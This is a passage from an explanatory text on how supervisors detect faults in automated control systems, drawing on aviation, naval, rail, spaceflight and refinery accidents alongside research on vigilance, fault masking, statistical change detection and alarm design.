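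The pilots' habits were also partly sensible, because speed and altitude show what the aircraft is actually doing. On Asiana 214, a careful look at the speed would have exposed the problem whatever the annunciator showed. But the speed falls only after the mode has changed, so a pilot who ignores the annunciator has less time to react.

Eye-tracking can show how long a pilot looked at the annunciator in total, but researchers also have to match each glance to the event to learn whether the pilot looked in the few seconds after a change. Even then, Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without understanding it, or know what it shows without having looked straight at it, for example because a colleague read it aloud. The missed glances in the 2007 study are more convincing because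 the researchers also recorded what the pilots did and understood.

Designers have tried to make the annunciator harder to miss. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) links accidents to pilots' mode confusion and argues for simpler, more intuitive mode displays. These would help when pilots miss a mode change, but less when they see the mode and misunderstand it. A clearer name or better training seems more promising for that problem.

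### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the aircraft's handling when its nose was unusually high. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It worked only with the flaps up and in manual flight, when pilots would most naturally assume that they alone were flying.

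On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated system, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain could stop it each time with a thumb switch, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee criticised Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and found that the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training had made the crew's task harder.

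No annunciator showed that MCAS was active. The pilots could see a wheel beside their knees turn as the stabiliser moved, but not what was moving it. Another automatic function turns the same wheel in normal flight, which made it even harder to tell that MCAS was acting.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They did not know about MCAS either, but they cut the electric power to the stabiliser motor, flew on using the hand wheel, and landed safely. As with the thruster checklist, they could remove a controller's authority without first identifying it. Such switches are worth providing for this reason, but the manual should still describe the function. A crew who do not know that something is acting have to work out that they need the switch while dealing with several other warnings.

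Knowing about MCAS was not always enough to prevent a crash. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, four months after Boeing told airlines how to respond. The crew cut power to the trim motor but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Human error or bad design?

When the navy released the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) in November 2024, it attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors". There is good evidence for this, and it is hard to argue that the designers had set the crew an impossible task. The Court found no evidence of a power or steering failure. The ship had gone onto autopilot less than two minutes before the first failed order, and the crew had switched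 correctly between autopilot and manual control earlier in the same hour. They also had a checklist whose first line would have solved the problem.

The phrase is less useful for preventing the next accident. The Court counted something as a direct cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Leaving the autopilot on passes that test, but so does the design, which kept the autopilot on when the officer ordered the thrusters round to 90°. If so large an order had disengaged it, the ship would have turned. With such a design, an accidental knock could take a ship off its heading, and the designers may have had good reasons for their choice. But the officer on watch could do nothing about it.

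The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and "hollowness", meaning unfilled posts throughout the organisation. The Court declined to search for a single root cause because this would hide how several factors interact. It also found no evidence that the navy had ever formally cleared the ship for survey work.

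Accounts of the McCain collision divide in much the same way. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) drew on the US Navy's report and attributed the collision largely to a simple human error over who had the helm. The trade publication Riviera emphasised the touchscreens, which let the crew send steering and throttle control to different stations, even by accident. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB put the Navy's lack of effective oversight first because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The accounts largely agree about what happened on the bridge but differ on how far back to trace the causes.

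One way to judge whether an error was the individual's is to ask whether other trained people, with the same controls and information, would probably have done the same. On the Aratere, three people at two consoles tried to take control in the way they knew and all failed, so it would be unreasonable to call that an individual's error. Pressing "execute" after the turning point is different, because a colleague's check could have caught the mistake. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission found that the bridge team had no robust shared picture of the planned passage and did not adequately monitor steering commands. Design and documentation explain most of the Lion Air crash. Asiana 214 falls somewhere between, since the mode was confusing but every pilot in the cockpit had the speed displayed in front of them.

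The explanation that investigators and prosecutors choose matters to the people involved. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Fines Ferry Operator for Grounding and Lack of Crew Training* (2026) reports that the ferry's owner, KiwiRail, pleaded guilty to safety offences and that a court ordered it to pay a fine of NZ$375,000 and NZ$25,000 in costs. After the loss of the Manawanui, military prosecutors instead charged individuals, and the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) announced in March that three officers would face a court martial for negligence. The allegations include a failure to disengage the autopilot, according to DCN's *Court Martial for Manawanui officers*. Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui* reports that the commanding officer has denied the charges. The two cases fall under different laws, so the contrast does not show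 that the naval officers were more to blame than the ferry's crew.

The three ship accidents share another cause, unfamiliar controls or procedures, which neither label quite covers. Several of the sailors on watch on the McCain had come from a warship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to an investigation report quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. New Zealand's Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, complained that the fleet's ships have too little in common, so people must learn new procedures whenever they change ships. The Aratere's crew had the same problem without changing ships. In an emergency, people tend to use the procedure they know best. They could do so safely if the same action always took back control on every ship in the fleet.

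## Why are changing conditions recognised late?

Some failures begin with a single event, such as a valve sticking open, but others build up while the displays look normal, so the supervisor learns of them only when little time is left. Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and its recognition by a person or an automatic monitor. A controller can lengthen this delay by compensating for the change and hiding its effects. People lengthen it when they are looking elsewhere or do not expect trouble. Automatic monitors add to it because they need several readings to tell a real change from random variation.

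### How a controller hides a fault

Masking occurs when a controller compensates for a growing fault, keeping the watched quantity normal until the controller runs out of range. Suppose a controller holds the water in a tank at two metres. The inlet valve can supply 100 litres a minute and customers draw 50, so the valve normally stays half open. Then a leak starts, and its rate grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. The controller opens the valve further each minute to replace the lost water. After 10 minutes the valve is 60 percent open and after 30 minutes it is 80 percent open, but the water is still at two metres.

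At 50 minutes the valve is fully open, so the controller cannot increase the supply any further. By then 1,250 litres have leaked away. The level starts to fall, but slowly, because at first the leak exceeds the extra supply by only a litre or two a minute. If the tank has a floor of ten square metres and the gauge resolves two centimetres, the gauge shows no drop for another 20 minutes, when the leak has reached 70 litres a minute. Had the valve stayed half open, the gauge would have shown a drop 20 minutes after the leak began. The controller held the level steady, as designed, and this delayed the first visible sign of the leak by 50 minutes.

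An alarm that sounds when the valve is 60 percent open would go off after 10 minutes, an hour before the gauge shows anything. But the valve also opens when customers use more water, so a demand of 65 litres a minute on a hot afternoon would set off the alarm without any leak. Comparing the flow through the valve with the flow measured on the customers' pipe would avoid such false alarms, but it needs another meter.

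Some controllers hide a leak only partly. A simple one might open the valve by an extra 10 litres a minute for each centimetre the level has fallen. It does nothing until the level falls, so a steady leak of 20 litres a minute would leave the tank two centimetres low. Many industrial controllers also add up past errors and keep adjusting the valve until the error has gone, which removes most of this trace. Supervisors can therefore tell less about leaks from the level when the controller holds it more closely to its target.

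The supervisor also cannot tell from a steady level how little reserve is left. At 45 minutes the tank looks as it did at the start, but the valve can supply only 5 more litres a minute. If customers then draw an extra 10, which the controller could easily have handled an hour earlier, the level starts to fall at once. The supervisor will probably blame the customers, because the level fell when their demand rose.

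### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet, with 274 people on board and the autopilot engaged. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the automatic throttles added power at about 10:11 after some turbulence, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not respond properly. It stopped producing thrust at about 10:12:42. The left engines were then producing more thrust than the right, and this imbalance turned and rolled the aircraft to the right.

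Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot could not use. It could only roll the aircraft back to the left with the movable surfaces on the wings. As it did so, the control wheels in front of the pilots also turned, but the autopilot could turn them by at most 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
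| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For a minute after the engine failed, the bank hardly changed while the autopilot turned the control wheel the rest of the way to its limit. The heading drifted by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll, and rolled faster as its speed fell. The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50. The aircraft rolled right over and dived, and the captain did not regain steady control until about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries.

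The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed.

The autopilot did not mask every sign of the problem. The airspeed fell from about 251 knots to 225, and the captain was watching it closely. The position of the control wheel, like the valve opening in the tank, showed how much correction the controller was applying, but pilots did not routinely check it and the captain's hands were not on the wheel. An alarm set at 20 degrees of wheel rotation would have sounded at about 10:13:10, 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 1 minute 40 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

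Boeing's training manual in effect told pilots to use the control wheel as a gauge. If an engine failed with the autopilot on, they were to add thrust, adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The NTSB argued that a captain flying by hand would probably have noticed the growing imbalance. This is plausible, because the captain would have had to hold the wheel over and would have felt it move further and further from the centre.

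Masking explains the delay only up to 10:13:43. During the next 67 seconds, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, displayed a bank increasing past 20 and then 45 degrees. It was right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

A Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the sea about five minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people aboard. Two automated controllers had masked the effects of a single fault. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces much of the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which established the sequence of events to the second.

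At 07:38:40 Universal Time the aircraft was climbing through 8,100 feet and needed less power, so the autothrottle began pulling both thrust levers back. The left lever moved, but friction or binding in the mechanism held the right one in place. The autothrottle therefore pulled the left lever back further than usual, until the two engines together gave roughly the thrust required. The speed settled at about 238 knots and the climb at about 2,000 feet a minute. These figures were probably close to what the pilots had selected, so pilots who checked only them would have found nothing wrong.

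The right engine was now pushing harder than the left, which tended to roll the aircraft to the left. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to compensate. The pilots had also selected a right turn to avoid bad weather. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators explained that the wheel should have returned to neutral once the turn was under way, but that pilots expecting a right turn could easily have taken its position as normal.

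At 07:39:40 the aircraft was still banked 15 degrees to the right. Eight seconds later its wings were level, although it was 29 degrees short of the heading the pilots had selected, and six seconds after that it was banked 7 degrees to the left. When an automatic voice warned of excessive bank, the aircraft was banked 37 degrees to the left. According to the case summary *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, the left engine's speed had by then fallen from about 92 percent to 35 percent, while the right engine's had stayed at about 92 percent. The captain, who may have thought the aircraft was banking too far to the right, turned the wheel left and steepened the bank.

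The aircraft had a monitor for this fault, which should have disconnected the autothrottle when the thrust of the two engines differed too much. The investigators calculated that all its conditions were met by 07:39:40, but it did not act until 07:40:10, after the aircraft had rolled out of control. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme argues in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) that the pilots would not have lost control if the monitor had acted on time, because the autopilot could still have rolled the aircraft to the right. The bank recorded when the monitor should have acted supports this, although the investigators had to estimate one of the monitor's inputs because the flight recorder did not store it.

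The fault had also gone unrecognised on earlier flights. Recorded data showed that the levers had split seven times before the accident. Lemme notes that in five of these cases the right lever freed itself and neither pilot noticed anything. The other two crews noticed only indirectly, one because the aircraft would not turn right and the other because the fuel was unbalanced. None of the crews reported the problem. The captain of the accident flight had commanded one of these earlier flights, ten months before the accident.

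The airline's engineers had dealt with 65 reported autothrottle problems since 2013. In nearly half of them, they cleaned electrical connectors. Some of the problems then seemed to go away, and the engineers stopped looking when the autothrottle's built-in test found no faults. But the test could not detect a lever that stuck only occasionally in flight. Each repair made sense on its own, and only someone who compared several years of reports with the flight data would have seen the pattern.

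Pilots in simulator trials in Jakarta and Las Vegas did not notice the split between the levers until they looked at the engine instruments, so it would be unfair to blame the accident crew for missing it. There is a stronger case for criticising how the crew monitored the flight path, since the pilots in the Jakarta trial had enough time to see that the aircraft was leaving its intended path. The investigators also found a 17-second gap between two routine callouts, during which the aircraft rolled from a right bank into a left one. They could not establish what the crew was doing in that time.

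### Why people miss what is on display

Researchers began to measure lapses in monitoring during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small steps, and report the occasional double step. They missed about a sixth of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

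Tiredness or boredom may explain Mackworth's result, but not what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993. In their flight simulation, volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system failed to correct a fault, the volunteers were supposed to notice and correct it themselves. For some volunteers, the system corrected the same share of faults throughout, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For the others, the share alternated between the two every ten minutes.

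After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. In a further test, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether reliability was constant or varied. The volunteers could therefore see the failures, but they seem to have shifted their attention to the manual tasks once the automation had behaved predictably for a while.

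Distraction by other tasks fits both air accidents better than a simple lapse of vigilance does. The China Airlines captain was busy with an engine problem and a falling airspeed. The crew had been flying for about ten hours, and it was about two in the morning by the captain's body clock, but the NTSB found no good evidence that fatigue or boredom had impaired the captain. The Sriwijaya pilots had to answer the radio, capture an altitude and reset an altimeter.

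Critics have questioned the term "automation-induced complacency" for this behaviour. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a similar task in 2009, define it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By this definition, every missed failure counts as complacency, however sensibly the person was dividing their attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had argued in 2000 that researchers should first work out how often a good supervisor would look at each instrument, and call people complacent only if they looked less often than that. A good supervisor would look less often at a gauge that has been steady for a year than at one that needs attention every minute, and so would sometimes catch a failure of the steady gauge late.

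The objection is good and matters for accident investigations. The Indonesian investigators suggested that complacency "might have" reduced the crew's monitoring. Their caution was appropriate because they could not tell where the pilots were looking. But the objection affects the explanation more than the finding. Whether or not they are to blame, people who divide their time between manual work and steadily reliable automation detect its failures later.

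Even someone who notices a failure promptly may be slow to understand it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined this in 1995 with a navigation task in which volunteers made decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. The system then failed, and the volunteers had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on more automation took longer and had a poorer grasp of the situation, a difficulty researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to volunteers passively reviewing what the system had worked out instead of working it out themselves.

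The loss was smaller in that experiment when people kept more of the decision. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested various ways of sharing a control task between a person and a computer. While the computer was working, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best arrangement for normal running will also be the best one for failures.

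Later findings have been mixed on how general this trade-off is. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but made people worse at handling failures. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator and reported in 2020 that they did not find it. The simulator was much closer to real work than most of the laboratory tasks, but simulator studies usually involve few crews, and crews differ a good deal, so such a study could miss a moderate effect. The laboratory results are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how large it is in a control room staffed by professionals.

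People may also leave automation in charge after they have seen it go wrong. The NTSB's report on China Airlines 006 mentions two earlier accidents in which aircraft ran off the end of a runway after their crews let the automatic speed control fly the approach. Both aircraft were flying well above the speed their crews had entered. A main instrument showed this, and the crews only had to switch the system off.

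### Telling a change from noise

An automatic monitor doesn't have lapses of attention, but its readings still vary by chance. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely they vary. A simple alarm might sound whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. If nothing has changed, it sounds about once in 370 readings. But if the quantity shifts permanently by one standard deviation, the alarm takes an average of 44 readings to sound, because most of the shifted readings are still within its limits.

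The cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects such a shift sooner by adding up small excesses. The monitor expresses each reading as *z*, the number of standard deviations above normal, subtracts an allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running sum *S* that never goes below zero:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *z* − *k*)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. With an allowance of 0.5, for example, readings of 0.9, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.6 would take the sum from zero to 0.4, 1.3, 1.0 and 2.1. None of these readings is remarkable, but a few more like them would set off the alarm.

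If nothing has changed, the readings average zero and subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back down. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, each reading adds half a standard deviation on average, so the sum reaches a threshold of 5 in about 10 readings. The sum will also occasionally reach the threshold by chance, without any shift. The table gives averages for a monitor that keeps one sum for rises and another for falls, with an allowance of 0.5.

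| Threshold | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 8 | about 170 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 465 |
| 8 | about 16 | about 9,600 |

With one reading a minute, a threshold of 5 gives about one false alarm per eight-hour shift. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces false alarms to about one a week but adds six minutes to the average detection delay. Too many false alarms also cause delay because people learn to ignore them, as the crew at Three Mile Island had learned to ignore a pipe that was always hot.

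The test can also improve the alarm on the leaking tank's valve. Suppose ordinary changes in demand make the flow through the valve vary with a standard deviation of 5 litres a minute. An alarm set at 60 litres a minute, only two standard deviations above normal, would then go off by chance about every 44 minutes. A cumulative sum that tracks only rises, with a threshold of 5, would give a false alarm about every 15 hours and still detect the growing leak after roughly 10 minutes. The simple alarm would often sound a few minutes earlier, but a supervisor who had already heard it several times that day might well ignore it.

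The same test applied to the water level would detect nothing for the first 50 minutes, because the controller keeps the level where it should be. Any other statistical method would also fail during this time, because masking removes the change from the level readings.

The figures in the table also assume that each reading varies independently of the one before. If a hot afternoon raises demand for hours, many readings in a row will be high and false alarms will be much more frequent. Taking a reading every second instead of every minute also does not make the test sixty times faster, because most of the extra readings repeat the same chance variation.

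The thrust monitor on the Sriwijaya 737 was designed to disconnect the autothrottle only when several conditions were met at once, so that a harmless difference in thrust between the engines would not trigger it. The engines' thrust had to differ, the flaps had to be nearly or fully retracted, and the autothrottle could not be in its take-off or go-around mode. The spoilers, panels on top of the wings that help to roll the aircraft, also had to be raised by at least 2.5 degrees, a sign that the autopilot was making a large roll correction. Because every condition had to be met, one wrong input could stop the monitor from acting at all.

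The investigators calculated that the spoiler angle was 3.7 degrees at 07:39:40, but thought the monitor had probably received a figure below 2.5. The designers had made the monitor treat an invalid spoiler signal as if the angle were large enough, but had not provided for a believable signal that was too low. The airline had never checked the sensor's adjustment because nothing had happened that required a check under the maintenance rules.

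In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires airlines to test for the sensor failure repeatedly. The FAA estimated the cost at $170 a test. Regular testing is the right remedy because a monitor that has failed silently looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### The time budget

Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly the process becomes dangerous. The supervisor, or an automatic system acting instead, has to detect the change, work out what is wrong and carry out a remedy, all before it is too late for the remedy to work.

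Suppose a supervisor has 20 minutes to respond after a process changes. A monitor that takes one reading a minute, with a threshold of 5, needs about 10 minutes to detect the change. If the supervisor then takes 6 minutes to diagnose it and 3 to act, the total is 19 minutes, just within the limit. If the plant raises the threshold to 8 because staff are tired of false alarms, detection takes about 16 minutes and the total rises to 25, which is too late. Taking readings twice as often would cut detection to about 8 minutes and the total to 17, provided the extra readings are independent. But 8 minutes is only an average, and some changes will take twice as long to detect, so the supervisor will still sometimes act too late.

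The time needed for diagnosis is often underestimated. On China Airlines 006, the flight engineer took about 80 seconds to try the throttle, watch the gauges and conclude that the engine had failed, which the NTSB considered timely. But the autopilot reached its limit only 61 seconds after the engine lost its remaining thrust. Boeing's training manual avoided this problem by putting the rudder correction, which is right whatever has stopped the engine, before any investigation of the failure.

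On Sriwijaya 182, nobody began to correct the thrust until it was too late to recover the aircraft. About ten seconds after the autothrottle disconnected, someone pulled the right lever back to idle, and the flight recorder stopped eight seconds later. Lemme calculates that, at the rate it was pulling out of its dive, the aircraft needed another 13,400 feet to level off and had about 2,000 feet left. A minute before the lever moved, the aircraft had been climbing through about 9,800 feet and still banking to the right. At that point the pilots could have disconnected the autothrottle and matched the levers by hand, as another crew had done in the same aircraft two days earlier.

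## What evidence should a supervisor be shown?

The pilots of Sriwijaya 182 would have seen the fault if they had compared the two thrust levers, but they were busy. A good monitoring system makes such comparisons for the supervisor. It needs a measurement of what the actuator did, preferably a second measurement of the effect on the process, and an alarm that sounds when either does not match the command for too long. Railways and space agencies have used systems like this for decades, but the measurements can also be wrong, which is a harder problem.

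### Measuring what moved

The simplest position sensor is a pair of switches. On the water tank's inlet valve, one switch would close when the valve is fully open and the other when it is fully shut. If neither switch is closed, the valve is moving or stuck partway. If both are closed, the switches or wiring are faulty, since a valve can't be open and shut at once. Fitting only the "shut" switch saves money but loses these distinctions. If the display treats "not shut" as "open", a valve that is stuck halfway or has a broken switch wire will appear open.

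Other sensors measure the whole range of movement. In process plants they commonly send a current of 4 milliamps for fully shut and 20 for fully open, so 12 means half open. The scale starts at 4 so that the zero current from a cut wire cannot be mistaken for a position.

A sensor on the supply to an actuator can mislead a supervisor, as the light on the Air Force relief valve did. In 1989, gas escaped during maintenance at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, and the explosion killed 23 people. A valve driven by compressed air should have isolated the pipework. According to a summary by the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the air hoses had been cross-connected, so the supply that should have closed the valve opened it. A pressure gauge on the "close" hose would have looked normal, but a switch on the valve would have shown that it was open. The company's own rules also required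 a second barrier, which would have held the gas back.

A downstream flow meter adds a second measurement, and the two together help the supervisor locate the problem. In the table, the supervisor has commanded the inlet valve to open.

| Position switch | Flow meter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Flow | The command worked |
| Open | No flow | Empty or blocked pipe, valve broken beyond the switch, or failed meter |
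| Not open | Flow | Failed switch, valve partly open, or failed meter |
| Not open | No flow | The command failed, or both sensors lost power |

The NRC's rule after Three Mile Island allowed a plant to have only a position switch or only a flow meter. With either one alone, a supervisor can mistake a failure for success. This would happen in the second row with only a position switch, and in the third with only a flow meter.

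### The disagreement alarm

A disagreement alarm sounds when the actual state does not match the commanded state within a set time. For example, when the controller commands a valve to open, a timer starts, and the alarm sounds if the valve's "open" position switch has not closed by the time limit. The alarm should also sound if the valve later leaves its position without a command.

The time limit needs care because a valve takes time to move. Suppose that the inlet valve's travel time is normally distributed, with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, and that one command in 10,000 fails altogether.

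| Time limit | False alarms per 10,000 commands | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 230 | about 1 in 230 |
| 11 seconds | about 13 | about 1 in 14 |
| 12 seconds | about 0.3 | about 3 in 4 |

Allowing two more seconds makes a nuisance alarm useful, and few processes are fast enough for that delay to matter. The table is optimistic, though, because real valves slow down in the cold and as they wear. Engineers should set the limit from recorded travel times and keep recording them. If a valve that used to take 8 seconds now takes 10, it may be about to stick, and staff can repair it before it does.

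The designer must also decide whose command to compare with the actual state. On HMNZS Manawanui, the thrusters did not respond to the officer's levers because they were following the autopilot. An alarm that compared the thrusters with the autopilot's commands would probably have stayed silent, since nothing was broken. One that compared them with the levers could have sounded within seconds of the first failed order. To avoid false alarms when the levers were resting in an old position, it could sound only when somebody moved a lever that was not controlling the thrusters. The message should then say that the autopilot is on, since "thruster disagreement" would have strengthened the officer's mistaken belief that something had broken down.

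### How a railway signal clears

Railways need proof of position because a driver cannot steer away from a badly set junction. Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. An interlocking is the equipment that prevents unsafe combinations of points and signals. In a typical powered installation, it clears a signal in these steps:

1. The signaller requests a route from one signal to the next.
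2. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use and that no train is standing on the points. If either check fails, the points do not move.
3. It commands the motor to push the movable rails across, and a lock then holds them in place.
4. Separate rods connect the movable rails to a set of electrical contacts. These complete a circuit only if the rails are within a few millimetres of where they should be and the lock has engaged.
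5. The interlocking compares this detected position with the commanded one. If they agree and the track ahead is clear, it locks the route and allows the signal to show "proceed".
6. It continues to check, and returns the signal to red if it loses detection of the points.

A signaller's request cannot clear a signal by itself. The driver sees a green light only after the equipment has checked the rails. Electrical contacts must pass a current to prove that the points are in position, so a cut wire has the same effect as points that failed to move. In either case the train stops, which delays the passengers but keeps them safe.

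This arrangement cannot protect a train that is already too close to stop if the points move after the signal has cleared. The wiring that carries the evidence can also be wrong. Near Clapham Junction in London, a technician mistakenly left an old wire where it could touch its former terminal. On 12 December 1988, the wire fed current to a signal's circuit, bypassing the equipment that detected trains. The signal failed to turn red behind a stationary train, another train ran into it, and 35 people died. Current is reliable evidence of safety only if it cannot come from another source, so railways need to test the whole circuit after anyone has worked on it.

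### How a spacecraft reports on a command

A spacecraft's controllers cannot inspect it in person, and their commands may take a long time to reach it. The European standard ECSS-E-ST-70-41, which defines the messages between ground and spacecraft, therefore uses separate reports where simpler systems send a single acknowledgement.

| Report | What success means for the antenna | What could still be wrong |
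|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The command arrived intact and in a valid form | The antenna may not be allowed to move |
| Start | The software has begun to carry it out | The motor may jam |
| Progress | A named step, such as releasing the brake, is done | A later step may fail |
| Completion | The software has finished carrying it out | The antenna may not be at 30 degrees |

Each report identifies the command it refers to, so controllers who have sent twenty commands can tell which one failed. A command contains four markers, one for each stage, that controllers use to request reports of success. The spacecraft reports failures even when controllers haven't requested a report, and includes a code for the reason. Making only the success reports optional saves scarce radio capacity on routine commands.

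If controllers request a report and none arrives, they cannot tell whether the spacecraft carried out the command, because either the command or the report may have been lost. If radio signals take 20 minutes to reach the spacecraft, controllers must wait at least 40 minutes before treating the report as missing. They can then safely repeat "turn to 30 degrees", because repeating it changes nothing if the antenna is already there. Repeating "turn 10 degrees further", however, might turn the antenna too far. Recovering from a lost message is therefore easier when the command names a final state rather than a change.

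The completion report is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the software that carried out the command. For an important command, supervisors need a separate measurement, such as the antenna's angle or the strength of the signal reaching Earth. When NASA's Galileo spacecraft tried to unfold its main antenna in 1991, engineers worked out that it had only partly opened. Their evidence included the current drawn by the motors, a smaller change in the spacecraft's spin than expected, and a sun sensor partly blocked by the antenna. None of these instruments was designed to monitor the antenna's opening, but their agreement was convincing because they were very unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

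### How many alarms are real?

When failures are rare, even a very accurate alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 fails, and an alarm catches 99 percent of failures but also sounds after 1 percent of successful commands. Of a million commands, 100 fail, and the alarm catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 succeed, but 1 percent of them, or 9,999, also set off the alarm. That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1 in 100.

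A control room that sends 1,000 commands a day would have about ten false alarms a day and one real failure every ten days. Staff who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every failure.

A second sign can improve this a great deal. The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given command failed are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, here 99 percent divided by 1 percent, or 99:

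*odds after the alarm* = (1 / 9,999) × 99 ≈ 1 to 101

If a second, independent sign with the same rates also indicates failure, it multiplies the odds by 99 again, to about 1 to 1, so about half of such double alarms are real. However, requiring both signs detects only 98 failures in 100.

The gain depends on the signs being independent. If both come from the same sensor, the second only repeats the first, and 1 alarm in 100 is real, as before. Even a small overlap in what causes their false alarms removes much of the gain. The table includes a case in which a tenth of each sign's false alarms share a cause with the other's, such as a dip in the power supply.

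| Rule for sounding the alarm | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms per million commands | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Both of two independent signs | 98 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| Both signs, a tenth of false alarms shared | 98 | about 1,080 | about 1 in 12 |
| Both signs, same source | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
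| Either of two independent signs | 99.99 | about 19,900 | about 1 in 200 |

Spending money to give two ordinary sensors separate power supplies and wiring may do more good than spending it on a better sensor.

The last row resembles railway practice, where any one missing proof keeps the signal red. This rule misses almost nothing but would stop trains constantly if each proof failed 1 percent of the time, so railways also need very reliable detection equipment. The rule suits railways because stopping a train is safe. For an aircraft or a reactor's cooling pumps, stopping may be the more dangerous error, and requiring two signs before acting makes more sense.

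### The valve at Milford Haven

All of this assumes that sensor errors are occasional and random. A sensor that is steadily wrong is worse, because every alarm and display that uses it will repeat its error. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later an explosion there injured 26 people, none seriously.

At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, liquid was flowing into a tall vessel that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones, but it could not leave because the outlet valve was shut. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failings that the control system showed the valve as open and that the refinery had not maintained its plant and instruments adequately. The vessel filled, and liquid flowed into the pipes that carry surplus gas to the refinery's flare. These pipes could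 not handle so much liquid. One broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire.

The operators had other evidence that something was wrong, but too much of it arrived at once. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion they received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read each alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do. The HSE also found that the screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators had to piece one together from separate pages.

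A better test of the outlet valve would have been to compare what went into the vessel with what came out. Liquid that enters and does not leave has to accumulate:

*rate of filling* = *flow in* − *flow out*

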